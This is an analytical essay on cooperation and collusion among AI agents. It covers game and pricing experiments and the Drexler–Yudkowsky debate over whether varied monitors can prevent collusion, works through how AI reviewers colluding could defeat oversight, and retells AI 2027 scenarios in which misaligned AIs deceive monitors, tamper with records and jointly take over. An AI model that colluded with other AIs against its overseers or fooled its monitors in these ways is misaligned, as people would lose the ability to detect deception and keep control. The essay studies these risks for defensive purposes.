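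Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let agents read the programs their opponents used in the previous round. Some agents were told to cooperate without deceiving anyone, some to deceive when it helped, and some to maximise their score. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. The cooperative agents often wrote defences into their programs or copied the other side's moves, so they had some protection even though opponents could read their programs.

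The researchers also tested whether models could tell from a program's code if it would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, even without informative class names and comments. That might be accurate enough for conditional cooperation in the earlier example, where at most a third of defectors could pass as cooperators. But the 239 programs came from an existing research library, and programs written to fool a model could be much harder to classify. An agent that makes its decisions inside a language model has no short program to inspect.

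### Exploitation by rivals, users and developers

Defences against a rival AI can be mostly technical. An owner can block prompt injection, keep the agent's final offer out of its conversation with the opponent, and let the agent walk away from a bad deal. These precautions require few resources and still let the agent cooperate with partners that reciprocate.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, are readier to exploit it and feel less guilty about doing so. An agent that relies on people's gratitude or shame will therefore get less cooperation from them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a customer-service agent that bends the returns policy for an unusually persistent caller. A fixed limit on what the agent may concede would prevent this without making the agent rude.

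Developers can exploit other people's trust by labeling a tough agent as cooperative. False labels lead conditional cooperators to mistake more defectors for cooperators. Once partners stop believing the label, developers whose agents do cooperate also lose its benefit.

The choice of model affects who gets the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Gemini consistently extracted more than a theoretical benchmark predicted, while Qwen3-Max tended to make passive counteroffers when selling. Owners may not notice such differences. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reports that model quality affected prices in Anthropic's trials of agents that traded on employees' behalf, but the employees did not notice.

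This finding also weakens the selection argument, because users who cannot see that a tougher agent earns more have little reason to switch to it. A large company that tracks thousands of deals could see the difference and would be much more likely to switch.

Tracking would also help outsiders catch a false label, but it takes many observations. The deceptive agents in *Cooperate to Compete* kept 62.2% of their promises, while ordinary agents kept 70.6%. An auditor would need to check roughly 200 independent promises to distinguish these rates with reasonable confidence, far more than most trading partners would see. Partners who cannot wait that long would need an enforceable contract, which protects them whether or not the label is true.

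## AI systems that cooperate against people

Two AIs that can settle their disputes peacefully have more to gain from jointly taking resources from others. Suppose A and B could together seize 100 units of computing capacity from people by using up 85 units of their own. If they expect to destroy 20 units fighting over the proceeds, they would keep only 80, a net loss of 5. If they trust each other to divide the proceeds peacefully, they would gain 15. A measure that removes the distrust between them therefore also removes a protection for people.

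*Cooperation*, another chapter of the AI Safety Book, gives two reasons why AIs might leave people out when they cooperate. Competition between groups encourages cooperation within each group, which could lead AIs to favour other AIs over people. Trading favours could have the same effect, because another AI can return a favour much faster than a person can.

### When the checkers side with the system they check

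Developers can use AIs to monitor other AIs, but this works only if the monitors report what they find. The LessWrong commenter who disputed McCluskey's reading of the takeover story feared collusion for this reason. People can rely on several imperfect layers of defence and deal with problems as they arise while AI instances act separately, but once millions of instances coordinate, they behave like a single agent that could prepare a takeover with almost no warning.

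Suppose 20 AIs review the work of a deceptive AI, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If all 20 always decide alike, that chance is 90%, and adding more reviewers does not lower it.

McCluskey finds it odd that so much discussion of AI risk treats collusion as harmful in general. He would suppress it only in narrow circumstances, mainly when people are checking whether an AI is deceiving them about something important.

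This exception may be broader than it sounds. If a company uses AIs to review code that other AIs have written, every review is partly a check for deception. The exception also doesn't cover some harmful agreements. For example, if two sellers' AIs agree to keep prices high, they harm customers without deceiving the sellers.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on preventing collusion

An older dispute is about whether people could prevent very capable AIs from colluding during such checks. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, wants people to question many superintelligent systems and have them criticise each other's answers. Sceptics reply that the systems would inevitably collude.

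Drexler answers that how easily AI systems can collude depends on conditions that developers can choose. Collusion is easy for a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is hard for a large number of systems with different training and opposed tasks, especially if they have few ways to communicate, they don't remember earlier questions, and a single informer could ruin their plan. Developers also have another reason to build systems this way, since varied critics catch more mistakes. Drexler claims only that some safe arrangements exist, so an example of an unsafe one does not refute him.

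Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, thinks it is hubris to expect this to work. If 20 AIs much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, he expects them to find a way, perhaps one that nobody had foreseen. They would not need similar goals, because each could model how the others think and cooperate with those likely to do the same. People could not join in because they cannot predict the AIs well enough.

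This disagreement affects whether rewards for informers would work. Suppose 20 AIs have a plan with a 60% chance of winning 100 units, which they would share equally. Each can expect 3 units if everyone stays silent. If people offer a reward of 4 units for exposing the plan, an AI that expects the others to stay silent should inform. But if the AIs all reason alike, each may conclude that if it informs, the others will too, and its share of the reward will be only 0.2 units, which is less than it can expect if they all stay silent. People could avoid this by promising 4 units to every informer, but that could take up to 80 units, and the AIs would have to believe the promise.

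The acausal trade that McCluskey favours relies on AIs treating their own choices as evidence of what similar AIs will do. Such reasoning could help rivals avoid a war, but it would also make AI informers harder to recruit.

In the LessWrong discussion, another participant questioned why AIs with unrelated goals would side with each other more readily than with people. A partly aligned AI might join people against the other AIs, which seems possible while people still have enough power to be useful allies. Yudkowsky also accepts that developers might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asks what those AIs could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use the weaker AIs to design and build defences first, so that later systems would have little chance of success even if they colluded.

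*ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* argues that the development of language models has so far supported Yudkowsky's view. All copies of ChatGPT are identical, whereas Drexler had expected more varied systems. This shows that developers have not chosen the diversity that Drexler relies on, but it does not show that the copies would collude.

Drexler's argument is fairly convincing for systems that answer isolated questions, but it is much less reassuring about agents that negotiate, because they usually need to communicate and remember past dealings. Repeated interaction and the ability to see what other agents do help sustain cooperation in social dilemmas, and Drexler lists both among the conditions that make collusion easy.

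### The peace between AIs in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a successful settlement between AIs that is disastrous for people. In its "race" ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps developing its AI despite evidence that its system Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. OpenBrain monitors Agent-5 with three older models, but two are too weak to understand it and the third is Agent-4.

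By 2028, China's most capable AI has recognised what Agent-5 is doing. The two systems have different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against people. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments give their AIs factories and military power.

In 2029, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which the two countries will replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch the replacement. Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, which did not want to fight each other. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

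In *AI 2027*, the AIs solve their commitment problem by jointly building a successor, one of the hopeful possibilities that Clifton lists. Cheating would be dangerous because a side that broke the agreement when the successor was 30% complete would have to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the new system. People in this story needed a way to check whose goals the successor would serve. Better methods for settling disputes between AIs would not have saved them, because the AIs already had an excellent one.

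This scenario assumes that both leading AIs are misaligned and that the governments fail to notice, and it is not evidence that events would go this way. McCluskey's proposal instead assumes a leading AI that is mostly aligned. If such an AI made the same treaty, its successor would presumably inherit some concern for people, and peace between the AIs would be good for everyone.

A follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, describes a race between several strong American companies. The government has Agent-4 and a rival company's Elara-3 test each other for misalignment, using copies isolated from their usual networks to prevent collusion. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has tampered with its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts cannot be sure which to believe. Mutual checks can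 therefore fail even without collusion, if people cannot tell which AI's accusations are true.

One commenter describes a later treaty in this scenario that limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and the leading Chinese AI to 50%, and leaves the rest for human institutions to distribute. People can therefore share in a peace between AIs, but only if someone at the negotiations has the power and the desire to secure their share.

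### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Pricing experiments provide the clearest evidence that current models can cooperate at people's expense without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw prices from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with its own sales and profits. The agents could leave notes for themselves but could not communicate with each other. In the prompt, the researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or price wars.

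Ordinary competition would have produced a price of 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first included a reminder that a lower price usually brings more sales, but the average price in the last 50 rounds was still 1.69. The second only re-emphasized the importance of profit, and it led to even higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the second prompt, and the average price was 1.79.

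The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected their decisions, the researchers returned to early rounds of the games and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agents then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to follow their rival's price cuts and increases for several rounds, which resembles the reciprocity that Piche and colleagues trained into their agents.

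Making AIs less inclined to fight could harm people who benefit from their conflicts. A price war, for example, is costly to both sellers, who would rather avoid it, but it benefits customers. The prompt that told Mistral's invented countries to think about de-escalation might well raise prices if shops used it. None of the pricing experiments tested such a prompt, but the effect of the inserted sentences suggests that it would raise prices.

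Agents can charge high prices without colluding if they fail to find a lower price that would earn them more. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the GPT agents' prices drifted above even the monopoly price and never settled, so the agents earned less than they would have by colluding successfully. Customers overpay in either case, but making retaliation harder would do little to prevent such mistakes.

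Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. That software may have been much simpler than a language model.

### Do more varied agents collude less?

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the conditions that Drexler expected to prevent collusion. The study used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and repeated several tests with GPT-5-mini. "Patient" agents were told to value future profits, while "impatient" ones cared only about the current round. The table shows how far average prices were above the competitive level.

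| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% | 36% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| Two patient, of different sizes | 21% | – |
| Three patient agents | 36% | – |
| Four patient agents | 11% | – |
| Five patient agents | 3% | – |

Hiding one seller's past prices from its rival greatly reduced collusion between the DeepSeek agents, as Drexler's argument would predict, but with GPT-5-mini, prices remained 42% above the competitive level. Adding a third seller raised prices, and the agents failed to settle on a collusive price within 1,000 rounds only when there were five sellers. Pairing a large model with a small one hardly changed the price, because the small model followed the large one's lead.

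Lee tested diversity more directly by putting inexpensive models from four companies into markets with four sellers. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each would earn a profit of 0.20 per round. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 could earn 0.34, while the other three would earn 0.08 each. Keeping prices high is therefore a social dilemma like those in the earlier experiments. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured.

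Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of it, compared with 72% for four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for four copies of a DeepSeek model. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined, because Gemini started with the highest prices and the other models followed. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

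In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high while its rivals charged a few cents less and won more customers. A regulator that punished only the firm leading the price increases would therefore miss the firms that gained most.

The markets had few sellers, repeated dealings and visible prices, all of which Drexler says make collusion easier, so these results do not refute him. But they suggest that using models from different companies is a weak safeguard by itself. They also show that agents can collude without exchanging messages, so a monitor that only reads their conversations could miss it.

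Collusion is not confined to markets. In the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face that Thornley discussed, many OpenAI agents worked together.

### What developers tell their models about other AIs

Some developers already have written rules telling their models to cooperate selectively. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to treat other agents much as it would treat colleagues, with reasonable good faith and some caution. If the agents around it drift towards something harmful or contrary to the wishes of the people they work for, Claude should not go along with them, even if they are copies of itself, and should tell a person if it can. For messages between agents, Anthropic suggests asking whether those people would approve of the messages if they fully understood them.

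OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, addresses the problem partly through rules about authority. Instructions in quoted text or tool output have no authority by default, so a model should treat a request from another agent that arrives this way as information, not an order. The Model Spec also tells models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources.

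Both sets of rules protect the people an AI works for better than they protect outsiders. A seller might fully understand why its pricing agent avoids a price war and be pleased with the result. To protect customers, the agent would have to apply its more general rules about harm and the law, but nobody in these markets had proposed an agreement that it could recognise as illegal. Lee's Claude agents were told only to maximise profit, so their high prices show that Claude's general training was not enough to prevent this outcome, but not that Claude would break an explicit rule against collusion.

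Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explicitly banning collusion reduces it. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini in its prompt to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The average price charged by two patient agents then fell from 2.31 to about 1.04. But *Institutional AI* (2026), which Lee summarises, found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion between pairs of agents that chose how much to produce. GPT-5-mini was one of its three models, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The type of market and the wording of the ban may matter, and Keppo and colleagues ran each version only five times.

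Even where the ban worked, firms would have a strong reason to delete the instruction, because the resulting price of 1.04 barely covers costs and is far below the competitive price of 1.47. Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could currently verify that the instruction was still there.

### Making cooperation selective

An AI that cooperates selectively has to recognise whom an agreement would harm. The messages in which A and B divide up computing capacity may look the same whether they own it or are stealing it. McCluskey's exception is also hard to apply, because an AI that is supposed to stop cooperating during tests has to know when it is being tested, and tests for deception often work only if it doesn't know.

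Developers could avoid this difficulty by using different systems for negotiating and monitoring. They could train only the negotiating agents to compromise, and give the monitors no memory of earlier cases and no way to contact the agents they check. This is close to Drexler's design. It costs more than using copies of one model for everything, and the monitors have to be capable enough to understand what they see, which the older models in *AI 2027* were not.

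People can also ask for results they can check without trusting the AIs. For some mathematical and engineering problems, an AI can suggest where to look for a solution while ordinary software checks that the answer is correct. Colluding AIs could slow the search down but could not get a false answer accepted. However, software cannot check the answers to most of the questions people would especially like to ask, such as whether a peace treaty between two AIs is safe.

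In markets, outside enforcement looks more dependable than banning collusion in the prompt. *Institutional AI* found that an external enforcement system reduced collusion. The kind of mechanism that makes AIs keep a useful contract can therefore also penalise a harmful one, as long as the enforcer can tell the two apart and the agents cannot overpower it.

The enforcer might itself have to be an AI if it must restrain very powerful AIs. *Cooperation* calls such a system an "AI Leviathan" and suggests it could help people resist AIs that seek power, but warns that people could lose control of the enforcer unless its dealings with them stayed transparent. In *AI 2027*, governments accept Consensus-1 as the guarantor of peace, and no other AI is left to oppose it by the time anyone could discover its real goals.
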